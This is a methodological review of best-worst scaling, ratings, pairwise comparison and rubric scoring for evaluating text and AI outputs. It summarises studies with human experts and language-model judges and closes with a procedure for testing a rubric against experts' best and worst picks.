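Kiritchenko and Mohammad list several weaknesses of rating scales that could explain the gap, besides differences in how people use the numbers. The same person may score the same word differently on different days. Some people favour one region of the scale, often the middle, which makes the differences between items look smaller. A scale with few points may have no score for an item that falls between two of them, while a scale with many points can overwhelm people.

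They directly tested only drift. People rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, and gave a different answer 37% of the time. Changed answers differed by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps. This is good evidence that ratings drift, but it doesn't show that best-worst choices drift less, because there was no matching test of choices and it is easy to slip by one point on a nine-point scale.

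In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton and colleagues (2019) compared how consistently people scored items with each method, using faces instead of text. They asked 332 people to judge how distinctive 30 faces were. Half rated each face from 1 to 9, and the other half picked the most and least distinctive faces from sets of five. Everyone repeated the task at least three days later. The correlation between a person's first and second scores averaged 0.66 for best-worst choices and 0.53 for ratings. When other people judged the trustworthiness of different faces, the averages were 0.76 and 0.63.

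The way items happen to be grouped can inflate split-half reliability, but it can't explain the higher correlation for best-worst scores in the distinctiveness study, because Burton and colleagues gave people new combinations of faces in the second session. However, each face appeared in five best-worst questions and received only one rating, so each best-worst score drew on more judgement.

Much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged over many people. They used Cronbach's alpha, which here estimates how well the scores would match those from another group of the same size. With eight people, alpha for distinctiveness was 0.70 for best-worst choices and 0.66 for ratings, and with 166 people it was 0.98 for both. The choice of method therefore matters more for a panel of four accountants than for a crowd.

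### What counts as an equal budget

Best-worst choices reached the same reliability as ratings with 70% fewer answers, three per term instead of ten. But each best-worst answer requires people to read four terms and pick two, so each term is read 12 times, compared with ten times for ratings. Measured by terms read, best-worst choices therefore took slightly more effort than ratings.

Reading time hardly matters for single words, because people read four at a glance and spend most of their time answering. With memos, reading is most of the work. An accountant will read memo B faster if it appeared in an earlier set, so the true workload lies somewhere between the two ways of counting, but a saving of 70% is unlikely with long documents. In *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, Orme (2018) promises better information from fewer respondents, but each respondent may have to work longer. This is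 also a vendor's claim, since Orme works for Sawtooth Software.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues measured how long each of four evaluation methods took. At Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, 20 people judged eight short texts, with five people assigned to each method. The texts were a good and a bad answer from each of four language models to a question about why the institute runs listening tests.

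| Method | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scored each text on a five-point scale | 26 minutes |
| Agreement | Said whether each text met each quality criterion | 33 minutes |
| Best-worst scaling | Picked the best and worst in sets of four | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | Compared every text with every other | 61 minutes |

The other two of the six methods were spoken and written comments. Ratings were the quickest, and their advantage in speed over best-worst choices is larger than the table suggests, because the people who made best-worst choices judged only honesty and comprehensibility, while everyone else judged ten qualities. Popp and colleagues estimated that a study with enough people to tell the eight texts apart would need 13 people and €69 using ratings, or 153 people and €1,170 using best-worst scaling. Those estimates extrapolate from groups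 of five, so the exact sums are unreliable.

All four methods ranked GPT-4 first overall and Mistral last. In the middle, pairwise comparison put Luminous ahead of Llama 2, while the other three methods put Llama 2 ahead. For comprehensibility, the best-worst ranking of the eight texts did not closely match any of the others. With five people per method, some of these differences are surely due to chance, and Popp and colleagues acknowledge that such small groups can't support firm comparisons between models. They also did not measure reliability. The study shows that ratings can be cheaper per session, but not whether a second group of five would have given similar ratings.

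In interviews, people who made best-worst choices complained less about repetition than those who compared pairs, but they found it hard to choose a best and a worst text. People using several of the methods were also unsure whether to judge a text by how faithful it was to the source or by how well it answered the question. No format will fix that problem, because accountants who disagree about what the charity's memo is for would disagree whether they gave ratings or made best-worst choices.

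### From words to summaries and long reports

A study of news summaries is closer to rubric testing, because people compared four outputs for the same task. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had four models summarise 100 articles from each of two collections. Online workers either rated each summary's factual consistency with the article from 1 to 5, or picked the most and least consistent of the four. Three workers judged every summary in each format.

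Which method was more reliable depended on the collection. For CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are about three sentences long, split-half reliability was 0.88 for best-worst choices and 0.46 for ratings. For XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long, it was 0.90 for best-worst choices and 0.93 for ratings.

Tang and colleagues convincingly attribute this to how much the summaries varied in quality. Most of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were accurate, so workers gave them a 4 or a 5, and the four models' averages all fell between 3.86 and 4.02. Workers who had to name a best and a worst summary had to look for differences. In XSum, one model averaged 2.79 and the others between 3.29 and 3.43, so the weakest was easy to spot with any method. Ratings may therefore be good enough when outputs vary widely in quality, while best-worst choices are worth the effort when most outputs are decent, as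 memos from several leading AI systems probably would be.

Each of these reliabilities is a correlation between two lists of only four numbers, the models' average scores, so it is unstable. The small lead for ratings on XSum could easily be due to chance, and even the large gap on CNN/DailyMail is less certain than its size suggests.

Results for individual summaries were much worse. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On CNN/DailyMail, it was 0.16 for best-worst choices and 0.04 for ratings; on XSum, it was 0.25 and 0.22. So the workers could tell which model was more accurate over 100 articles, but often disagreed about which summary of a particular article was best. This is a serious limitation for testing a rubric for a single task, because such a rubric has to score individual outputs correctly. Experts should do better than online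 workers, but a tester would need to check that they do.

Small changes made both formats more reliable. A ten-point scale raised the reliability of ratings to 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.95 on XSum. For best-worst choices, the researchers also asked annotators to rate the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, and gave larger differences more weight. Reliability rose to 0.92 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.93 on XSum, and agreement on individual summaries rose to 0.29 and 0.31. The extra question takes a few seconds once someone has read the texts, so it would be sensible to add it to a test with memos.

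People disagree more about what makes a longer text good. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared the reports in each of 5,651 pairs. The study used pairwise comparison, and nobody rated the same reports, so it can't show which method is better. Experts often disagreed even when comparing reports directly. Two experts agreed on the better report 71.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

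The advantage of best-worst scaling over ratings could grow or shrink with longer texts. It grew as Kiritchenko and Mohammad moved from words to awkward phrases. But annotators might make careless comparisons when they have to keep four memos in mind, while a rating requires attention to only one memo at a time. None of the experiments with words, faces or summaries used items long enough to show which effect is larger.

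### Repeatable scores and accurate ones

Scores are reliable if they come out the same when someone repeats the measurement, and valid if they track what they are supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid. Most of the evidence for best-worst scaling concerns reliability, because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers. To measure validity, they need to compare the scores with something other than the judgements themselves.

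In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) collected best-worst choices about 1,034 words on four properties: how pleasant a word is, how emotionally arousing, how concrete, and how early in life people learn it. Other researchers had already scored the same words with ratings or, for the age of learning, by asking people for a number. Hollis and Westbury used the time people take to recognise each word as a yardstick and checked which scores predicted it better. Meaning affects recognition, so more accurate scores should predict the times better.

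For age of learning, the best-worst scores accounted for 44% of the variation in recognition times and the older scores for 35%. For arousal, the correlation with recognition times was 0.16 for best-worst choices and 0.04 for ratings. For concreteness, the two methods did about equally well, although best-worst scores did better on a second measure, the time people need to decide whether a word is concrete or abstract.

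The exception was pleasantness, for which best-worst choices did better with one, two or four answers per word, the methods were level with eight, and ratings were slightly ahead with sixteen. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured nearly the same property and found best-worst scores more repeatable even with twenty answers per term. The two results are compatible because, once there are enough ratings to average out the noise, greater repeatability adds little and other differences between the formats start to matter.

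Hollis and Westbury suspect that best-worst choices and ratings measure slightly different things. If ratings were merely noisier, predictions from ratings should catch up with those from best-worst choices as the data grow, but for three of the four properties they seemed to level off lower. One possible reason is that "arousing" has several senses, and people who rate one word at a time may switch between them, while seeing four words together may keep everyone to the same sense. The difference could also have arisen because the best-worst choices and the older scores came from different people, but Hollis and Westbury think this unlikely because earlier work found that students and online workers give similar scores.

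A method can predict word recognition times better without being a better measure of the property it is meant to capture. Best-worst scores for arousal lost their advantage over ratings once Hollis and Westbury controlled for other properties of the words, such as length and frequency. The scores may therefore have predicted recognition times better because they also reflected something else that affects recognition. The advantage for age of learning survived the same adjustment, but the two methods did equally well when the researchers compared them with more direct evidence, namely tests and records of when children actually know or meet a word. On the largest of these, the correlations were 0.673 and 0.668.

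Burton and colleagues also tested validity by asking 389 people to rank some faces in groups of three, after they had used both formats to judge the attractiveness of 30 faces. In all six groups, each person's best-worst scores predicted these rankings better than that person's ratings did. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours best-worst scaling, since ranking is also a kind of comparison. When averaged across all participants, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.99, so the choice of format made almost no difference to the averages.

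Popp and colleagues compared people's judgements of the eight texts with a computer's measure of each text's similarity to a reference answer. All four methods did well, but the researchers had used the same measure to pick the bad texts, so a failure by any method would have been surprising.

To test a rubric, experts' choices need to be both repeatable and valid. If the choices are mostly noise, even a perfect rubric will seem to disagree with them, so more repeatable choices make the test fairer. Validity is harder to check. The word studies could use recognition times or children's vocabulary, but memos have no measure that is as convenient. For the memo about the charity's deposit, someone would have to wait two years to see how the deposit turned out.

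Best-worst choices alone can't show whether any of the memos are good, but Burton and colleagues suggest adding an "anchor" question that ties each person's scores to a fixed point. For faces, the question might be whether you would lend this person money. For memos, the accountant could say which of the four are good enough to send to the charity's trustees.

### When a language model makes the choices

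If language models could make best-worst choices as well as people do, researchers could afford to collect many more of these choices. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, tested this with GPT-3.5, which later models have long since surpassed. They gave it the same sets of four tweets that people had judged for Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, and asked which tweet in each set expressed an emotion such as anger the most and which the least. They also asked it to rate the tweets.

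The scores from the model's best-worst choices correlated with the human scores at 0.78. The best rating scale reached 0.62 when the model rated one tweet at a time and 0.66 when it rated four in the same prompt, so seeing other tweets explains only a small part of best-worst scaling's lead. Pairwise comparison did about as well, at 0.77, but needed roughly six times as many answers for a small sample of the tweets. The wording of the rating scales mattered a great deal. The model, too, did poorly with bare numbers, and its ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 without descriptions had a correlation of only 0.15.

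Bagdon and colleagues raise the objection that their human scores came from best-worst choices, which gave that format an advantage. When they repeated the experiment with 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100, the two formats performed about equally. When they had the model judge all six emotions at once, as the people had done, ratings scored 0.73 and best-worst choices 0.69. Most of the headlines had low emotion scores, and ratings can reproduce this skew, whereas best-worst choices spread the items out. Each format seems to be better at reproducing scores that people gave in that same format.

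*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) applied newer models to answers from a historical survey. In 1845, the Bavarian government asked its forestry offices how common various animals were, and the foresters answered in their own words. For example, they wrote that ducks covered the river "in whole swarms" and that lynxes very rarely crossed over from Tyrol. The researchers arranged 1,000 of these answers in 2,000 sets of four and asked three models which answer in each set described the most common animal and which the least common. Seven German-speaking postgraduates each judged 50 of the sets.

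Cohen's kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.43 for the best and worst picks combined. It was 0.43 between people and DeepSeek-V3, 0.41 between people and GPT-4, and 0.32 between people and Ministral-8B, a much smaller model. The two larger models could therefore stand in for another postgraduate on this task. They agreed more with each other (0.56) than with people. Haider and colleagues suggest that the task may be easier for the models or that the models may be alike. If they are alike, adding another model to a panel would provide less independent evidence than adding another person. Most of the foresters' answers were only three to ten words long, and the study did not compare the picks with ratings.

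Duong, Luong and colleagues (2025) used best-worst choices to classify sentences by emotion in *CHEER-Ekman*. The 1,350 sentences each described part of the body showing an emotion, as when someone nervously runs his fingers through his hair, and two people had labelled each sentence with one of six emotions. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, read sets of four sentences and picked the ones that showed the most and the least joy, then did the same for fear and the other emotions. Each sentence was labelled with the emotion for which it had the highest counting score.

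They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 31.6 when it named the emotion directly, and 40.2 when it made best-worst choices in two sets per sentence. Its score rose to 50.6 with 36 sets per sentence and then levelled off, at 49.8 with 48 sets and 49.5 with 72. A model trained on labelled examples scored 49.6. The one-point lead over that model is too small to mean much, especially as 36 was the best of several settings. The gain over asking for a label is large, but reaching 50.6 meant showing the model each sentence 144 times on average.

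Bagdon and colleagues had gained far less from extra sets. Going from two per tweet to twelve raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.78 to 0.79. The tasks and models differ, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that adding sets doesn't reliably fix a model's judgements. If a model misreads a sentence the same way every time, more sets won't correct the error.

All three studies used sets of four items, so they don't show whether a model chooses better from three items or from eight. *Taboo language across the globe* cites earlier research that found six items per set to be the best compromise between quality and efficiency when people judge words. Six is probably too many for long documents.

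## Experiments in which experts both compared and scored the same work

Legal work is much closer to the charity's memo than words, faces or news summaries are, and lawyers have both compared and scored it. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 US lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and showed them AI outputs for 30 legal tasks, including writing a checklist for closing a share purchase and rewriting a clause in the client's favour.

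### Legal work at three levels of quality

The tasks and their rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which have between 2 and 26 criteria, and other legal experts reviewed them.

The researchers needed a standard of quality that didn't depend on either of the two judging methods they were comparing, so they had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write every output and told it how good to make each one. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". A method succeeds if it ranks the three levels in that order.

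For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The two methods alternated from task to task, so nobody judged the same task both ways. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, judgements pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
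| Share of single judgements that match the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Three outputs need either three pairwise comparisons or three scores, so comparing them took about 40% as long as scoring them. The lawyers did not make best-worst choices, but picking the best and worst of three outputs would also show which output is better in each of the three pairs.

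### Why the two measures of success differ so much

For the first row of the table, Yang and colleagues ranked the three levels in each task by combining all the lawyers' choices or averaging all their rubric scores, then correlated that ranking with the intended one. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0. The second row shows the share of individual lawyers' judgements of single pairs that matched the intended order, with equal rubric scores counted as half a match, so guessing would average 0.5.

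Pooling many lawyers' comparisons turns a weak individual tendency into a much more reliable ranking. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for a typical task. If each of them independently had a 67% chance of picking the higher-level output, the majority would pick it about 93% of the time. The actual results were similar, with the pooled comparisons ranking "good" above "intermediate" in 93% of tasks, "excellent" above "good" in 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97%.

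Pooling improved the rubric scores much less. Their averages put the same pairs in the right order in 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks. Averaging cancels individual lawyers' mistakes, but it can't cancel a fault in the rubric that affects everyone's scores, such as the lack of a criterion for what makes the excellent output better.

The rank correlation is therefore more useful to someone who wants to rank AI systems and can collect many judgements. The 0.669 matters more to someone who has a few outputs and a small panel, because if three lawyers are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right only about 74% of the time.

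The lawyers also often disagreed with each other. Any two of them favoured the same level in 55.3% of cases, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. That is almost exactly the rate one would expect if each lawyer independently had a 67% chance of picking the higher level. But the researchers had generated 50 versions of every output, so two lawyers rarely read the same texts. Lawyers who compared identical memos might agree more often, but the data can't show whether they would, because only three pairs of outputs came up twice.

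### Where the rubrics lost the order

The lawyers' scores were spread over the whole range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy. The researchers then took each criterion that awards points and compared every score for an output at one level with every score for an output at another level. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties.

Even the widest gap in quality made little difference to the points awarded. The excellent output received more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Excluding ties, it scored higher only 57% of the time. Some of these differences arise because two lawyers can disagree about whether an output meets a criterion, not because the outputs differ.

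A criterion on which all competent memos tie can still identify incompetent ones. But when most criteria give the same result for excellent and intermediate work, the few that differ and the scorers' inconsistencies determine which total is higher.

The content of the rubrics explains part of this. Harvey described the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 matched at least one of the six qualities in the prompt, most often completeness. Such a rubric can check whether a memo makes the expected points but may miss how deeply the memo analyses them.

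The rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. These deductions could have hidden the better outputs' advantage, so Yang and colleagues removed them and ranked the levels again. This hardly changed the rankings based on the lawyers' scores. "Excellent" ranked above "intermediate" on 19 of the 30 tasks, up from 17, and still ranked above "good" on 16.

Deductions greatly affected the results from an automated grader. From the lowest level of output to the highest, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but it deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The excellent outputs therefore had the lowest net score. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. It had to count every instance of a fault, and the better outputs were longer, so they had more room for repeated faults. Anyone testing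 a rubric with an automated grader would benefit from reporting positive and negative points separately.

### What a prompt can and can't establish about quality

The intended order reflects only the quality levels requested in the prompts, and a careful reader might disagree with it. When GPT-5.4 compared the outputs without a rubric, it preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. The researchers had tried other ways to vary quality, some with agreement of up to 90%, but chose a harder test so that the comparisons would not be trivial. The lawyers' 67% may therefore reflect the accuracy of the labels as much as the lawyers' judgment.

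A bigger problem is that the outputs differed in length. The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. The longer output in a pair was the higher-level one 99.3% of the time, so always picking the longer one would have been more accurate than any lawyer in the study.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the intermediate one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. If the excellent memo had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate memo had about 1,500. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, and they preferred it in 43.7% of the new ones.

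Yang and colleagues interpret this with a simple model. Suppose that length adds $L$ to the excellent output's chance of winning when it is the longer one and subtracts the same amount when it is the shorter one, and that all other differences add $Q$ in both cases:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. About two-thirds of the original advantage is associated with length and one-third remains, although the margin of error for the remaining share is 6% to 57%.

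In this model, the excellent output would win about 57% of the time against a rival of equal length, which is close to the rubrics' 54%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because all 300 pairs included an excellent output and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. But if the lawyers' preference for longer outputs was a bias, it may account for most of the advantage of comparisons over rubrics.

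The lawyers' preference for longer outputs may not have been a bias, since a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions and a model that has to write more may add useful analysis. The size of the difference in length also mattered little. Lawyers picked the higher-level output 64% of the time when the two outputs were closest in length and 66% when they were furthest apart. One would expect a larger increase if they were simply rewarding length.

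Two other results raise doubts about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience matched it in 74% of their comparisons, but those with at least 20 years matched it in only 56%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be chance, but senior lawyers may also have a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the order in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers, but it may have recognised the length and style that the prompt produced in another Claude model. With the rubrics, it matched the order only 47% of the time.

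The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise, or thorough but unclear. The researchers also generated outputs with mixed qualities, which no lawyers judged. GPT-5.4 again recovered the order better by comparing (58%) than by scoring (45%).

The study is therefore good evidence that the rubrics missed most of the difference between the three levels, but much weaker evidence that the lawyers' comparisons reflected legal quality. A test of a rubric should at least check whether the outputs experts choose as best are also the longest.

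### Painting experts who used both methods

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had every expert both compare and score the same items. They set no order in advance and instead measured how well the experts agreed with each other. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with 50 of flowers and birds, 50 of landscapes and 50 of figures. Each category had its own panel of five, who judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

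The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each aspect. After a two-day break, they compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Comparing every painting in a category with every other would have taken 1,225 pairs, so they judged 612.

| Measure of agreement | Pairwise comparison | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W among the five experts' rankings | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the rankings of two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
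| Correlation between one expert's ranking and the whole panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Fleiss' kappa on individual pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Kendall's W is 1 when all experts rank the paintings identically and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement. By this measure, comparisons produced more agreement than scoring in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

The first three rows overstate the advantage. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating per aspect, so the rankings from comparisons drew on far more judgements. The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and seven on ratings. In 108 hours they could have rated every painting about 15 times, and averages of 15 ratings would have been steadier than single ratings.

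The last row is a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into choices, so that a painting rated 4 beats one rated 3 and equal ratings are a tie, then measured agreement on the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was still higher for real comparisons. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings and on 28.7% when the choices came from their ratings. However, a five-point scale can force a tie between two paintings when the expert prefers one. The experts had also seen every painting before they started comparing, which may have helped. The advantage for comparisons is probably real, but smaller than the top of the table suggests.

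The experts also used the same scale differently, even though they had a description of every score and could look at reference paintings for each one throughout the task. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the ends of the scale, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless recommend collecting ratings as well. Comparisons within a category can't show whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting, or whether either is any good. The researchers therefore looked for paintings that the experts had rated almost identically, up to two each at scores of 2, 3 and 4. They used these as fixed points to place the order from the comparisons on the 1-to-5 scale.

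As a check, they calculated the scores with two statistical models. The models' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. Some of that improvement is automatic, because both models used the same fixed points, and two models can produce the same wrong score. The reasoning behind the method is still sound, because ratings took only 6% of the experts' time and supplied fixed points, which comparisons alone can't provide. For the charity's memos, an accountant who has picked the best and the worst could rate each of those two in a few seconds, which would serve much the same purpose as Burton and colleagues' anchor question.

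### Research proposals that experts scored, ranked and discussed

In both experiments, the experts worked alone. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied what happens when experts discuss their answers before settling on them. They recruited ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 short research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers judged each group of three. These four gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, ranked the three with ties allowed, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers.

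The researchers ranked the proposals, but Baig and colleagues took the preferences in their dataset from the overall scores. If a researcher gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2, the dataset records a preference for the first. Baig and colleagues do not report how well the rankings agreed, so their results can't show whether ranking works better than scoring. The researchers also saw the three proposals side by side, so their scores were not entirely absolute.

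They measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The main result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, combines the effects of discussion and of counting only strong-confidence preferences. Agreement fell to 49% with discussion alone and rose to 59% with the confidence filter alone. It was clearly better than chance only for strong-confidence preferences after discussion, which made up about a fifth of the comparisons. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points, and the difference between 59% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

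Baig and colleagues argue that discussion adds information, because averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion. Their analysis of 129 disagreements makes this plausible. In 17% of them, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix both. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Experts may never settle those differences. A rubric that fixed the weights in advance would make the scores agree more often, even though the experts still disagreed about the weights.

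Agreement rose further when the proposals' scores differed by at least two points. Among preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, it rose from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, although only 18 comparisons were left. For proposals that answered different questions, it rose from 64% to 79%, with 135 comparisons left. The final benchmark limited how often each proposal could appear, and had 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

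That estimate is indirect. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answer different questions, so the preference is the difference between two scores that one researcher gave on separate occasions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the check sometimes compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark also depends heavily on that person's taste.

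The logit model predicts this effect of the gap, which supports using widely separated outputs to test a rubric. If other experts would probably make the same choices, a rubric that contradicts those choices is more likely to be wrong. But such a test is also easier to pass. A rubric may reliably rank an excellent memo above a very bad one and still be useless for choosing between two good ones.

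### Yes-or-no criteria for health answers

Work at Google, by contrast, supports better scoring instead of comparison. Metwally and McDuff (2025), in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, started with Likert scales, which are rating scales whose points stand for levels such as "poor" or "excellent". They replaced each broad question with several narrow yes-or-no questions. For example, instead of rating how well an answer uses a patient's data, someone might say whether it mentions the patient's high cholesterol.

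The full list of narrow questions was too long for people to answer, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model read each patient's query and the AI's answer and drop the questions that didn't apply. It classified questions as relevant or irrelevant the same way as a panel of three medical experts 77% of the time. This was accurate enough that evaluators agreed with each other about as much as when the experts had chosen the questions.

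Evaluators agreed with each other significantly more when answering the yes-or-no questions than when using the Likert scales. The shortened list took less than half as long as the full list and about half as long as the Likert scales.

The yes-or-no questions were also better at detecting worse answers. The researchers took 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and had a model answer health questions about each of them twice. One answer drew on all the person's data. For the other, they removed the most relevant measurements and told the model not to use personal data. An automated grader using the yes-or-no questions consistently scored the first answer higher. With the Likert scales, the difference was smaller and less consistent. This was a fairly easy test for criteria that the researchers had designed with personal data in mind. The test of the lawyers' rubrics was harder, because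 depth and nuance are harder to turn into items on a list.

Metwally and McDuff showed that people who score one answer at a time can become faster and more consistent if they get better questions. They did not ask anyone to compare answers, so their result doesn't show that yes-or-no criteria are better than comparisons.

### Whether the weakness lies in absolute judgement or in vague scales

The poor performance of ratings has two possible explanations. People may be bad at judging one thing in isolation, in which case they need something to compare it with, or the numbers may be too vague, in which case sharper criteria would be enough. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result fits both explanations, since their raters saw one term at a time and used a nine-point scale that left much to interpretation.

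Medicine provides some evidence that vagueness is a large part of the problem. According to *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, evaluators may fall back on standards from their own experience when the boundaries between scores are unclear. Similarly, *SmartPlus* reports that eye specialists often disagree when classifying a disease of premature babies in which the blood vessels of the retina become abnormal, mainly because they draw the line between levels of abnormality in different places. Two specialists could agree about which of two eyes is worse and still disagree about whether either one has the disease.

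Experts can avoid this problem by comparing pieces of work, which doesn't require a line, or by using a precise criterion, which draws the same line for everyone. Two accountants will almost always agree on whether a memo names the penalty for early withdrawal, but they will agree less often on whether it ends with a clear recommendation, because each has to decide what counts as clear. A yes-or-no criterion therefore also needs wording that leaves little to decide.

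But vagueness can't be the whole explanation. The painting experts had written descriptions and reference paintings for every score, and they still agreed less when they rated than when they compared. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested this more directly by having evaluators mark the errors in translations, either one translation at a time or with two side by side. Marking errors is a fairly specific task, yet evaluators agreed more when they could see two translations. They also agreed more when they only ranked the two, though they declared more ties and so missed some subtle differences.

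One language model's results hint that scoring proposals separately instead of comparing them may reduce accuracy less when a single judge does all the scoring. Two judges can disagree about where the lines between scores fall in a way that one judge can't. Fable 5, the most accurate of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of pairs when given both proposals together and in 58% when it scored them separately to two decimal places. However, both figures are so close to chance that they would probably be similar even if the format mattered.

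Both explanations are probably partly right, and precise criteria probably solve much of the problem for facts that a reader can check. But neither explains the legal results very well. The lawyers' criteria were fairly specific, and when two lawyers scored the same output, their agreement was moderate. The rubrics failed mainly because most criteria got the same result for excellent and intermediate work.

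A more precise rubric can even make this kind of failure more likely. If the writer replaces "shows good judgement" with a checklist of five facts, the scores will be more consistent, but they may no longer reflect judgement.

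## How a rubric is tested against best-worst choices

Researchers found the weakness in the lawyers' rubrics, which had seemed sound, only when they compared the rubrics' scores with judgements that lawyers had made without a rubric. A best-worst test makes the same kind of comparison, using experts' best and worst picks as the judgements.

### Collecting the outputs and the choices

The tester first gathers several outputs of differing quality for each task, usually four. If all four are equally good, the reviewers' picks will be close to random and no rubric can predict them. *FinProBench* varies the quality by including an expert's work alongside model-written or deliberately degraded versions. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into answers to medical questions and found that rubrics, including HealthBench's, were worse at detecting some types of error than others. Inserted errors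 are useful because the tester knows exactly what is wrong with the output.

It is better to test a rubric on outputs from several systems and people than on outputs from one model told to write well or badly. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric captures that kind of difference. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, criticizes the legal study by Yang and colleagues for using one model in this way.

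Next, the tester removes model names and anything else that reveals the source, labels the outputs A to D and shuffles them separately for each reviewer. Without the shuffling, a reviewer who tends to favour whatever comes first would seem to favour one system.

The reviewers need the same expertise as the rubric's writer, but they must not have written the rubric or seen it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics for business questions and scored answers with them before looking at an automatically generated rubric and the automated scores. In the judgements they completed, they called the generated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable every time, and the automated scores 96% of the time. Yet their own earlier scores correlated with the automated ones at only 0.54, and only 40% were within ten percentage points of them. People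 can honestly accept a score they would not have chosen, so approval afterwards is a much weaker test than an independent judgement.

Each reviewer reads the task and all four outputs, picks the best and the worst, and writes a sentence or two explaining each pick. The statistics can be calculated without these explanations, but they help the rubric's writer fix it. If three accountants praise memo B for noticing the 30-day condition in a grant agreement, and the rubric has no criterion about it, the writer knows what to add.

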